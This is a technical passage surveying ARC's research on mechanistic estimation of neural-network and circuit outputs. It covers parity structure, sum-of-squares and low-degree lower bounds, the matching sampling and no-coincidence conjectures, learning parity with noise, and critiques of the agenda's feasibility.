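A badly chosen list can also be worse than no list. Suppose we want to estimate the sum of 10,000 numbers, each +1 or −1 with no apparent pattern. If we presume that each number averages 0, our estimate is 0, which is typically off by about 100. If someone then points out only the +1s, the estimate rises to about 5,000. Christiano and colleagues think this is unavoidable for an estimator that accepts arguments without accounting for how they were selected.

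### Exact algebra for XOR gates

An estimator can record each parity of bits exactly, without such a list. For every node that is an XOR of inputs, it stores the set of those inputs. At an XOR gate, it combines the sets of the gate's two inputs and removes anything that appears in both. In the two-route circuit with ±1 bits, where multiplication is XOR, p and p′ both get the set {1, 2, 3, 4}. Their product gets the empty set, so the output is always 1. The parity of a nonempty set would average 0 over uniform inputs. With n inputs and m gates, this takes about nm bit operations, however large the parities are.

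Gaussian elimination extends this to several parities at once by finding how many of them are independent. If r are independent, each combination of values that can occur has probability 2⁻ʳ over uniform inputs. For example, the ten row parities and ten column parities of a 10 × 10 grid have one relation among them, so r is 19. All 20 are even with probability 2⁻¹⁹, twice what we would get by treating them as independent.

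The method does not work directly on AND gates, because the AND of two parities is not a parity. It can still handle a circuit with a few of them by splitting into cases. If one input of an AND gate is fixed at 0, the output is 0, and if it is fixed at 1, the output equals the other input. Both cases remove the gate, so for a circuit with t AND gates we can run elimination on 2ᵗ cases and add up the results. Ten AND gates require 1,024 cases, but a hundred require about 10³⁰, and SHA-256 has thousands. A fast exact method for all circuits is unlikely to exist. XOR and AND gates can build any circuit, so such a method could count the solutions of any logical formula, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

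An approximate version could treat the output of each AND gate as a new input with its own mean. Suppose p′ equals p except that its sign flips when ten further bits are all 1. If z is −1 in that case and +1 otherwise, then p′ = pz and pp′ = z, so the average of pp′ is 1 − 2/1,024, or about 0.998. This is correct despite the high-order relation between p and p′. But the estimator would treat different AND gates as independent, which is wrong when they share inputs.

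### Searching for parities by running the function

We can also look for parities in a function's outputs, without examining its gates. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm runs a ±1-valued function f on inputs of its choice and finds every set S whose Fourier coefficient f̂(S) is larger in absolute value than a threshold τ. There are at most 1/τ² such sets, because the squared coefficients sum to 1.

The algorithm starts with all 2ⁿ sets and divides them into those that contain the first bit and those that do not. It estimates the total Fourier weight of each group and discards any group whose weight is too small to include a coefficient of size τ. It then divides the remaining groups by the second bit, and so on. After n rounds, each remaining group contains a single set.

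After k rounds, a group consists of all sets that have the same members, U, among the first k bits. To estimate its weight, the algorithm draws two independent settings y and y′ of the first k bits and one setting z of the other bits. The average of

f(y, z)·f(y′, z)·y_U·y′_U

is exactly the weight of the group. Both runs must use the same z, which is why the algorithm needs to choose its inputs. Two random inputs would almost never agree on so many bits.

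Suppose f agrees with the parity of 50 unknown bits out of 100 on 75% of inputs, with no other pattern. The parity's coefficient is 0.5, so its weight is 0.25. A thousand pairs of runs per round are enough to distinguish 0.25 from 0. The whole search takes about 200,000 runs, although there are about 10²⁹ possible sets of 50 bits.

Sampling can estimate the average of f over uniform inputs without the search. The search is useful when the input distribution changes. For example, if the 50 bits start to have even parity on every input, we can predict that the average of f will rise from about 0 to about 0.5.

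However, the search infers a pattern from observed outputs, and ARC wants an estimator that derives its answer from the function's definition. In ARC's example, a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average output of a network with n input bits. The estimator then checks 100 inputs, and the network outputs 1 on all of them. ARC thinks the estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the estimator has found no structural reason for the other inputs to produce 1 as well. Sampling would return 1, which is probably much closer to the truth. ARC accepts this because it believes that a short explanation exists whenever the network always outputs 1, and that the estimator should need that explanation before it changes its answer. By this standard, a Fourier search could suggest which parities to include in a list of cumulants, but their values would have to come from the update rules.

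The search also finds nothing when a function's weight is spread over many tiny coefficients. One example is the XOR of 50 AND gates, each with its own two inputs. All 2¹⁰⁰ of its Fourier coefficients have size 2⁻⁵⁰, and elimination would need 2⁵⁰ cases. But mean propagation gives the exact average, 2⁻⁵⁰, because the gates are independent and each has mean 1/2 in ±1 form.

### Coefficient tensors for two-layer networks

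ARC's proposal for networks with one very wide hidden layer uses Hermite coefficients, the counterpart of Fourier coefficients for Gaussian inputs. The estimator receives as advice the Hermite coefficients of f, the weighted sum of the hidden units before the final activation function. The coefficients of degree d form a tensor, a table with d indices that each run over the inputs. Low-degree terms may cancel completely, as they do in the network with eight alternating units in a plane, but what remains still appears in the degree-4 tensor.

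The estimator has to turn these tensors into the cumulants of f, from which it can work out the average of the final output. For a function with only degree-2 terms, let T be its symmetric table of coefficients. The second, third and fourth cumulants are

- κ₂ = 2 times the sum of TᵢⱼTⱼᵢ
- κ₃ = 8 times the sum of TᵢⱼTⱼₖTₖᵢ
- κ₄ = 48 times the sum of TᵢⱼTⱼₖTₖₗTₗᵢ

where each sum runs over all values of the indices. Neighbouring copies of T share an index, so the copies form a ring. For f = x₁x₂, the table has 1/2 in two places and 0 elsewhere, which gives cumulants of 1, 0 and 6. A direct calculation confirms them. For example, E[x₁⁴x₂⁴] − 3 = 9 − 3 = 6.

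Higher-degree tensors can connect in many more ways. Four copies of a degree-4 tensor have 16 indices, and 366,336 ways of pairing them contribute to the fourth cumulant. Symmetry reduces these to three different sums, but computing the hardest one directly takes about n⁶ multiplications for n inputs, or 10¹² for 100 inputs. ReLU units also have terms of unlimited degree, so the full sum has infinitely many terms.

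When ARC published the proposal in 2025, it had solved only the first half of the problem. It could fit the necessary tensors into the advice as long as the hidden layer had more units than the number of samples used in sampling. It also believed that an algorithm could learn the tensors while SGD trained the second layer. The summation remained unsolved unless the hidden layer was so large compared with the input that brute force was fast enough. For other cases, ARC was looking for efficient ways to compute the sums and recognise negligible ones. It warned that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice because of its complexity.

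### Other families of distributions

An estimator can also track a whole approximate distribution. Wu describes a general recipe of this kind, which he calls a deduction-projection estimator. It alternates between two steps:

- **Deduction:** compute exactly what the next layer does to the current distribution.
- **Projection:** replace the result with the closest distribution from some simple family.

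The designer chooses the family and the measure of closeness. In covariance propagation, the family is the set of all Gaussians. Wu suggests mixtures of Gaussians, or sums of independent one-dimensional features, as more expressive families. He also suggests that the choice of family can replace advice, since it determines which kinds of structure the estimator keeps.

This approach never gives a squared quantity a negative average, because every intermediate state is a real probability distribution. But the family must still be able to represent the relevant structure. A mixture of Gaussians can represent four bits with even parity by placing a narrow Gaussian at each of the eight allowed strings. For n bits, the same construction takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ Gaussians.

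A better family for parities is the set of uniform distributions over the solutions of XOR equations. Gaussian elimination then handles every XOR gate exactly, but the family handles AND gates poorly. Let u and v be independent fair bits and w = u AND v, so that (u, v, w) has four possible values. No XOR equation holds for all four, so the closest member of the family is uniform over all eight strings. Projecting onto it makes w an independent fair bit, although w is 1 only a quarter of the time, a probability that mean propagation computes correctly.

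Wu also tested estimators of this type, though not on hidden parities. For rare outputs of small language models, methods based on simplified versions of the recipe did much better than plain sampling. Importance sampling, which favors inputs likely to produce the rare output, did better still. On a small network trained for an algorithmic task, training to maximize the estimated accuracy often gave higher final accuracy than training on the standard loss.

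### Why consistency is not enough

Forbidding impossible estimates may not be enough to fix truncated estimators. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that respects sum-of-squares proofs, which show that a quantity cannot be negative by writing it as a sum of squares, and they would consider this a major step. But for XOR equations, estimates can pass every such check up to a very high order and still be badly wrong.

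*Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022) explains the checks by imagining a charlatan who claims to know solutions to a set of equations. We can ask the charlatan for the average, over those solutions, of any polynomial up to degree d. We then check that the answers add up correctly, agree with the equations and never give a square a negative average. A set of answers that passes these checks is called a pseudoexpectation.

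For example, the charlatan might claim that three ±1 variables x, y and z add up to zero. This is impossible, since a sum of three odd numbers is odd. At degree 2, the charlatan can say that each variable averages 0 and each product of two averages −1/2. The average of (x + y + z)² is then 3 − 3 = 0, as the claim requires. At degree 4, (x + y + z)·xyz must also average 0, because its first factor is always 0. But it expands to yz + xz + xy, which averages −3/2 according to the earlier answers.

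Some false claims survive for much longer. A 3-XOR system consists of equations that each fix the product of three ±1 variables. A small system without a solution is

- x₁x₂x₃ = 1
- x₁x₄x₅ = 1
- x₂x₄x₆ = 1
- x₃x₅x₆ = −1

Every variable appears twice, so multiplying all four equations gives 1 = −1. This contradiction does not appear in moments up to order 3, because we can give the four products their required values and set the averages of all other products of one, two or three distinct variables to 0 without making the average of any square up to that order negative. It appears at order 4, where the first two equations imply x₂x₃x₄x₅ = 1 and the last two imply that it is −1.

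In large random systems, the contradiction appears only at an order proportional to the number of variables. *Tight Size-Degree Bounds for Sums-of-Squares Proofs* (2015) states that for 8n random equations in n variables, with high probability for large n, every sum-of-squares proof that the system has no solution needs degree at least αn, where α is a positive constant. *Sum of Squares Lower Bounds from Pairwise Independence* (2015) traces this kind of bound to work by Grigoriev in 1999, which Schoenebeck rediscovered in 2008. *Explicit Lower Bounds Against Ω(n)-Rounds of Sum-of-Squares* (2022) constructs specific, non-random 3-XOR systems with the same property.

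The misleading moments come from a procedure much like a truncated estimator. It multiplies the equations together in every possible way, but discards any result with more than D variables, where D is a chosen maximum order. If the remaining results fix the value of a product, that value is used as the product's average. Otherwise, the average is presumed to be 0. Random equations overlap so little that any route to a contradiction passes through a product of very many variables, so below that order the values never conflict. The average of any squared polynomial also stays non-negative, because it is a sum of squares, one for each group of parities whose products with each other are fixed by the equations.

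Under these moments, all 8n equations hold. But for large n, almost no such system has an assignment that satisfies more than about 71% of them. So if an estimator accepted a false argument that its inputs satisfy all the equations, checking low-order moments for consistency would not reveal the error. Checking moments up to order d takes n^O(d) time, which is exponential if d is proportional to n. Gaussian elimination finds the contradiction in about n³ steps.

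Lower orders are enough if there are many more equations. According to *Lifting Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds* (2019), sum-of-squares proofs of fixed degree fail on random 3-XOR systems in n variables when the number of equations per variable grows more slowly than √n. *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the n^(k/2) Threshold* (2025) cites a theorem of Hsieh, Kothari and Mohanty that, for 3-XOR and a fixed accuracy, degree 2ℓ is enough with n·√(n/ℓ)·log n equations, up to a constant factor. With 10,000 variables and a small ℓ, this is at least on the order of a million equations, whereas elimination needs only slightly more than 10,000.

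### The low-degree method in statistics

Statisticians face a related problem when testing whether data contain a hidden signal or only noise. The low-degree method considers all polynomials of the data up to some degree D. If none of them clearly distinguishes the two cases, researchers take this as evidence that no fast algorithm can. The sample sizes that Tang and colleagues give for detecting high-order cumulants depend on this kind of evidence.

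Parities are a well-known exception. Suppose the data are m random 3-XOR equations in n variables, with right-hand sides that are either random or come from a hidden solution. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) reports that low-degree polynomials fail to tell these cases apart when m is far below n^(3/2), although elimination needs only slightly more than n equations. *Information-Computation Gaps in Quantum Learning via Low-Degree Likelihood* (2025) finds the same exception in learning quantum states. Its version of the method predicts that a class called stabilizer states is hard to learn, but known algorithms learn them quickly by a form of elimination on the measurement results.

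Defenders of the method usually argue that elimination fails on noisy data. If 1% of the right-hand sides are wrong, the chance that 10,000 equations contain no error is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* suggests that the n^(3/2) threshold may be more meaningful than the true one because it also applies to noisy data.

Hopkins made this defence precise by conjecturing that if polynomials of degree D cannot distinguish signal from noise, then neither can any noise-tolerant algorithm that runs in time roughly n^D. The conjecture applies when the pure-noise data consist of independent bits and relabelling the n underlying items does not change the distribution of the data with a signal. *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (2020) showed that it fails for real-valued data, because a single real number can encode a lot of information, and that it also fails without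 the relabelling condition.

*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) then refuted the conjecture with all its conditions in place. Its counterexample relies on algorithms that, unlike elimination, tolerate noise and can recover a polynomial from a list of its values even when most of them are wrong. This may work because small groups of a polynomial's values can look random, as they do in polynomial hash functions, even though all the values together determine the polynomial.

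*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives further counterexamples by constructing noisy k-XOR problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm although the low-degree method suggests they take exponential time. These problems do not meet Hopkins's symmetry condition. Judging by its title, *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) refutes another form of the conjecture. Its author credits Alon Rosen with suggesting that small-bias spaces, the slightly dependent bits that Naor and Naor introduced, could remove randomness from the construction.

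Most of these counterexamples depend on special algebraic structure, such as an error-correcting code, so the low-degree method may still be a good guide for data without it. Tang and colleagues' sample sizes could then be about right for the cumulants of a typical network layer. But if a network has learned modular addition or a checksum, an algorithm that looks for that structure could need far fewer samples.

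## Does every such function have an explanation that can be found?

Good advice can fix the errors of a truncated estimator, as the list of eleven cumulants did for the two-route circuit. ARC conjectures that suitable advice exists for every function, however high the order of its structure. Even if that is true, finding the advice may take far too long. It could be easier to find for a trained network, because one can observe how training produced the network.

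### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle. Let M be an architecture, such as a type of neural network, with parameters θ and two random inputs, c and x. The task is to estimate the average of M's output over x for a given c. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator, and every θ has an explanation π at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every tolerance ε the estimator

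- takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of M,
- has a squared error, averaged over c, of at most ε² times the average variance of the output over x, and
- is "mechanistic".

Sampling with 1/ε² runs satisfies the first two conditions without explaining anything, so only the third condition, that the estimator be mechanistic, makes the principle nontrivial. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator must deduce its answer from the structure of the function instead of extrapolating from a sample of outputs. ARC's rule of thumb, which it admits is not entirely correct, is that such an estimator avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. Without a formal definition, nobody can prove or refute the principle in general, but ARC can still test individual estimators against the first two conditions.

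Parities are a natural test because sampling error depends on the output's variance and not on its Fourier degree, so the principle allows no extra error for high degree. The two-route circuit with ±1 inputs always outputs 1. Its variance is therefore zero and the principle requires an exact estimate, but cumulant propagation returns 0 for every K below 5.

ARC's first version of the principle had no context input c, so the explanation could contain the average and the estimator could output it. A random context prevents this. Suppose we multiply the output of the two-route circuit by the parity of 100 context bits. The average over x is now +1 or −1 depending on the context, and a short explanation cannot list the answers for all 2^100 contexts. But it can include the fact that the two routes compute the same parity. The estimator then replaces their product with 1 and computes the parity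 of the context bits directly.

The principle requires accuracy only on average over contexts. A context could encode an arbitrary program, and π cannot describe the structure of a program chosen after π is fixed.

### A bias too large for chance

ARC's case for the principle starts with a circuit that has 100 input bits and one output bit. Mean propagation gives a probability of 0.5 that the output is 1, but the true probability is 0.49. If the circuit's 2^100 outputs were independent coin tosses, their average would typically be within about 10^−15 of one half. A gap of 0.01 would be so unlikely that we would not expect it in even one of the circuits that can be described in a trillion bits. Something about the circuit must therefore cause the gap. ARC thinks this cause can be explained, and describes two kinds.

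The first is that gates share inputs, as in the XOR of two AND gates where mean propagation gave 30/64 instead of 16/64. An explanation can identify the shared input, which lets the estimator correct its answer without running the circuit.

The second is that only ten of the input bits may matter. There are then only 1,024 different cases, and 49% of them could easily give a 1 by chance. The explanation only needs to name the ten bits, because the estimator can check all 1,024 cases itself.

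The second case also shows why ARC aims to match sampling rather than always beat it. With time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check half the cases and assume the rest average one half. Its expected squared error is about 1/8,000, compared with about 1/2,000 for sampling. This is only a fourfold improvement because the remaining error comes from cases that have no pattern to explain.

We also have to allow for the number of places where a coincidence could occur. Hilton, an ARC researcher, gives the example of a family of possibilities that each take 10 bits to specify and each have a 1% chance of occurring. There are 1,024 of them, so about ten should occur by chance. Only a clear excess over that number would need an explanation.

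### The no-coincidence conjecture

Because "mechanistic" has no definition, ARC has also proposed a related conjecture that is fully formal. Eric Neyman of ARC sets it out in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The conjecture builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect an explanation, even if nobody could prove it.

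The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which map different inputs to different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Say that C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture asserts that there is a verification algorithm that runs in polynomial time, takes a circuit and an explanation, and satisfies two conditions:

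- For every circuit with property P, it accepts some explanation of polynomial length.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, it accepts no explanation at all.

Property P would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has about a 2^−n chance of giving an output that does too. If the outputs were independent, the probability that none did, which is property P, would be about e^(−2^n), or about 10^−455,000 for n = 20. ARC's suggested way of drawing random circuits can produce at most about 10^70,000 different circuits of that size, so we would not expect any of them to have property P by chance. Some do have it for a reason that is easy to describe. The circuit that flips every bit, for example, turns the final n zeros into ones.

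Sampling does not make the problem easy. In a typical circuit, about one in 2^n of the relevant inputs gives an output ending in n zeros, so for large n a few random runs would miss all such inputs. ARC rejected an earlier version, in which the coincidence was a circuit always outputting 1, partly because a verifier could check that with a few runs and no explanation.

The 99% is essential because requiring 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The 1% allowance lets the verifier accept circuits whose structure makes P plausible without proving it. For example, suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. Only 2^n cases matter, so the probability of P is about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier must accept every such circuit that has P, and it may accept the others too because circuits of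 this kind are very rare.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, given a plausible further assumption. If so, refuting any of those stronger versions would count against either the conjecture or the assumption.

There is little direct evidence so far. Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments with small reversible circuits, those with property P had very obvious structure that caused it. Small circuits may be a poor guide, since large ones have room for less obvious structure. The informal notes *refuting NCP* express the view that the principle should hold for many compressible systems but not in general. They list some attempted formal versions, which their author later marked as not counting.

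### How random reversible circuits approach k-wise independence

ARC suggests drawing a random circuit with n² layers. Each layer divides the 3n bits at random into groups of three and applies a random reversible gate to each group. After one layer, the result for any single input is exactly uniform, because a random gate is equally likely to send its three bits to any of the eight possible values.

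Pairs of inputs need more layers, because two inputs that differ in one bit give results that can differ only within one group of three after one layer, which is far from independent. When a random gate receives two different inputs, its outputs are equally likely to differ in any of the seven nonzero patterns, which contain 12/7 ones on average. The number of differing bits therefore grows by a factor of about 1.7 per layer at first, then levels off near half of all the bits. With 60 bits, this takes roughly ten layers.

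Similarly, the outputs for any k different inputs become more like k different random strings as layers are added. For small k, this is nearly k-wise independence, the property that makes the outputs of polynomial hash functions look random in small groups. According to *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025), Gay and colleagues proved that the remaining dependence between outputs is exponentially small for circuits of polynomial size.

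Near-independence of pairs of outputs is enough to show that property P is rare. Let N be the number of inputs ending in n zeros whose outputs also end in n zeros. N has mean 2^n, and if pairs of outputs are close enough to independent, its variance is also about 2^n. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the probability that N = 0 by about 2^−n, which is about one in a million for n = 20. The much smaller figure of e^(−2^n) comes from treating all the outputs as independent. This assumption is stronger than k-wise independence for small k, and it cannot be exactly right for circuits short enough to write down.

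Cryptographers also study the stronger, unproven claim that long random reversible circuits are pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient test can distinguish them from random permutations. In their work on obfuscating circuits, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues use a related assumption that builds on a conjecture of Gowers.

### Random neural networks as a baseline

Dunbar and Aaronson look for neural networks that behave like random functions and could replace reversible circuits in the conjecture. They estimate the correlation between a very wide network's outputs for two different inputs, taken over random Gaussian weights. Under an approximation for wide networks, this correlation shrinks towards zero as layers are added exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has mean zero for a standard Gaussian input.

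The Hermite expansion shows why. Its degree-k terms again contribute in proportion to ρᵏ, where ρ is now the correlation at the previous layer. The constant term contributes the same amount whatever ρ is, so a nonzero mean creates correlation even between uncorrelated inputs. ReLU has a positive mean, and the correlation between two initially uncorrelated inputs rises to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 over three layers and eventually approaches 1. If we subtract 1/√(2π) from ReLU to give it mean zero, which tanh already has, a correlation of 0.5 instead falls to about 0.05 after ten layers.

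This baseline is weaker than the one for reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson show only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small in the width, and making it exponentially small may require exponential width.

Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, in which the coincidence is that no input made of +1s and −1s makes all n output values negative. As stated, this coincidence does not seem rare enough. There are 2^n inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability 2^−n, so the expected number of such inputs is 1. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have no such input, so a verifier cannot accept all of these and also reject 99% of random networks, as the conjecture requires. Using only half of the output values would avoid the problem, since the expected number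 of inputs that make them all negative would be about 2^(n/2). Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true, but they say that if it is false, circuits that nobody can explain could be common.

### Learning parity with noise

Either conjecture, if true, would guarantee only that an explanation exists. Learning parity with noise is the standard example of a problem whose short explanation is easy to check but apparently infeasible to find.

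Let s be a secret string of n uniform random bits. Each sample consists of a new uniform n-bit string a and a label. The label is the parity of the bits of a at the positions where s has a 1, but it is flipped independently for each sample with probability η, a constant strictly between 0 and 1/2. The assumption is that no randomised algorithm running in time polynomial in n can recover s from such samples, except with a probability that shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in n.

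Suppose n is 1,000, the noise rate is 10%, and we have a table of 10,000 samples. If the labels were random, the chance that any of the 2^1,000 parities matched 90% of them would be about 10^−1,300. The match is therefore an outrageous coincidence, and it is explained by s, the 1,000-bit string that defines the parity. Anyone who has s can check it against the table in a fraction of a second. Finding s is hard because Gaussian elimination fails when some labels are wrong, and the best known algorithms for a constant noise rate take time nearly exponential in n.

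One of ARC's ideas is that the explanation could be a compressed description of θ. If we know s, we can compress the table by replacing its 10,000 labels with a list of which ones are wrong, which takes about 4,700 bits. Adding the 1,000 bits of s gives 5,700, a saving of more than 40%. The difficulty is that finding this compression means finding s.

The table is consistent with the matching sampling principle. Suppose a program draws a random row and checks whether its label matches a parity chosen by the context. A random parity matches about half of the rows, so an estimator that doesn't know s can do well on almost every parity by answering one half. Only someone who already has s, or something close to it, could choose a parity whose match rate is far from one half. The table does show that proving that explanations exist would not provide a way to find them.

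The same concern applies to networks, since cryptographic constructions can hide a trained network's behaviour from efficient tests.

### Building the explanation during training

ARC responds with a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". It claims that for every training algorithm that turns a random seed into parameters, there is an explaining algorithm that receives the same seed, takes at most a constant multiple of the training time, and produces a suitable explanation. The estimator's error must match that of sampling when averaged over both seeds and contexts. If the explaining algorithm takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

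This answers the objection when training itself creates the hidden structure. If an algorithm draws s from its seed and uses s to generate the table, the explaining algorithm can read s from the same seed and does not have to solve the noisy parity problem.

The explanation may then contain claims that the estimator cannot check. Suppose training draws a million random functions and keeps the one with the highest average output. The explaining algorithm can output the claim that the average is unusually high because of this selection, but it has no short proof. ARC accepts such claims because the guarantee covers the explaining algorithm and the estimator together. If the estimator had to check every claim itself, ARC would allow it more time by a factor of the length of θ, but ARC doubts this would be practical.

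The harder case is an algorithm that creates structure quickly without computing the reason for it. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an earlier ARC post, argues that if an explanation is no longer than the model, a random search for the explanation should take no longer than a random search for the model. This holds for the noisy table, because a random search would need around 2^1,000 attempts to find s, but far more to find a table of random labels that some parity matches so well. However, someone can generate such a table in seconds by choosing s first, and the argument does not cover such direct constructions. In this example the seed contains s, but ARC needs something similar to hold for every training algorithm.

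Explanations can also be longer than the rules they explain. ARC's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that can be written in perhaps 200 bits. The explanation for a correlation in the grid might involve a pattern of 250 cells. ARC argues that a pattern can cause a large correlation only if it appears often by chance, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find it. ARC considers this plausible but says it has neither a strong argument for the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

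Gradient descent may be an easier case than an arbitrary algorithm. It usually fails to find parities of many unknown bits, even without noise, so a network trained on the noisy table would probably memorise labels without using s. The estimator would then not need s to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. But if the table came from outside, the explaining algorithm could not find s in the seed and would have to treat the labels as facts about the data.

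### Facts that come from the data

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, is mainly about such facts. A language model may continue "Barack" with "Obama" only because that word follows in the training data. The network contains no deeper explanation, so an explaining algorithm has to accept some regularities as given. But if it also accepts as given that the model behaves well whenever it is prompted to, it has explained nothing useful about safety.

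Matolcsi also doubts that the search would focus on the right facts. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not connected the two. A search for better explanations might rediscover the theory of gravity, which the model never used, and this could take much longer than training. He reports that ARC researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, and his own estimate was much lower.

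In a 2026 reply, an ARC researcher says that the plan has since changed. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system and to accept facts without explanation only when they come from an unknown data distribution. For example, if losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to win against a particular opponent, ARC should be able to derive that figure more accurately than by playing a set of games. A network with a trillion parameters would get one explanation of roughly that size, which must be good enough for typical questions. Answering a highly specific question might require extra advice about as long as the question.

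This makes the goal clearer and easier to test, and removes the need to decide which of the network's computations deserve an explanation. It also makes the goal more ambitious. The 432-parameter network in AlgZoo is a purely computational system with a known input distribution, yet ARC could not estimate its accuracy as well as sampling does. ARC may have missed an explanation, but nobody has yet found one of the required quality, even for a network this small.

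The reply defers the question of data. ARC plans to learn simple facts about the training distribution and derive the network's behaviour from them. ARC argues that "the model always behaves nicely" would not count as a simple fact, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. In an earlier exchange with Matolcsi, another ARC researcher agreed that any realistic application to alignment will have to deal with facts about the training distribution, because the models learn from real-world data.
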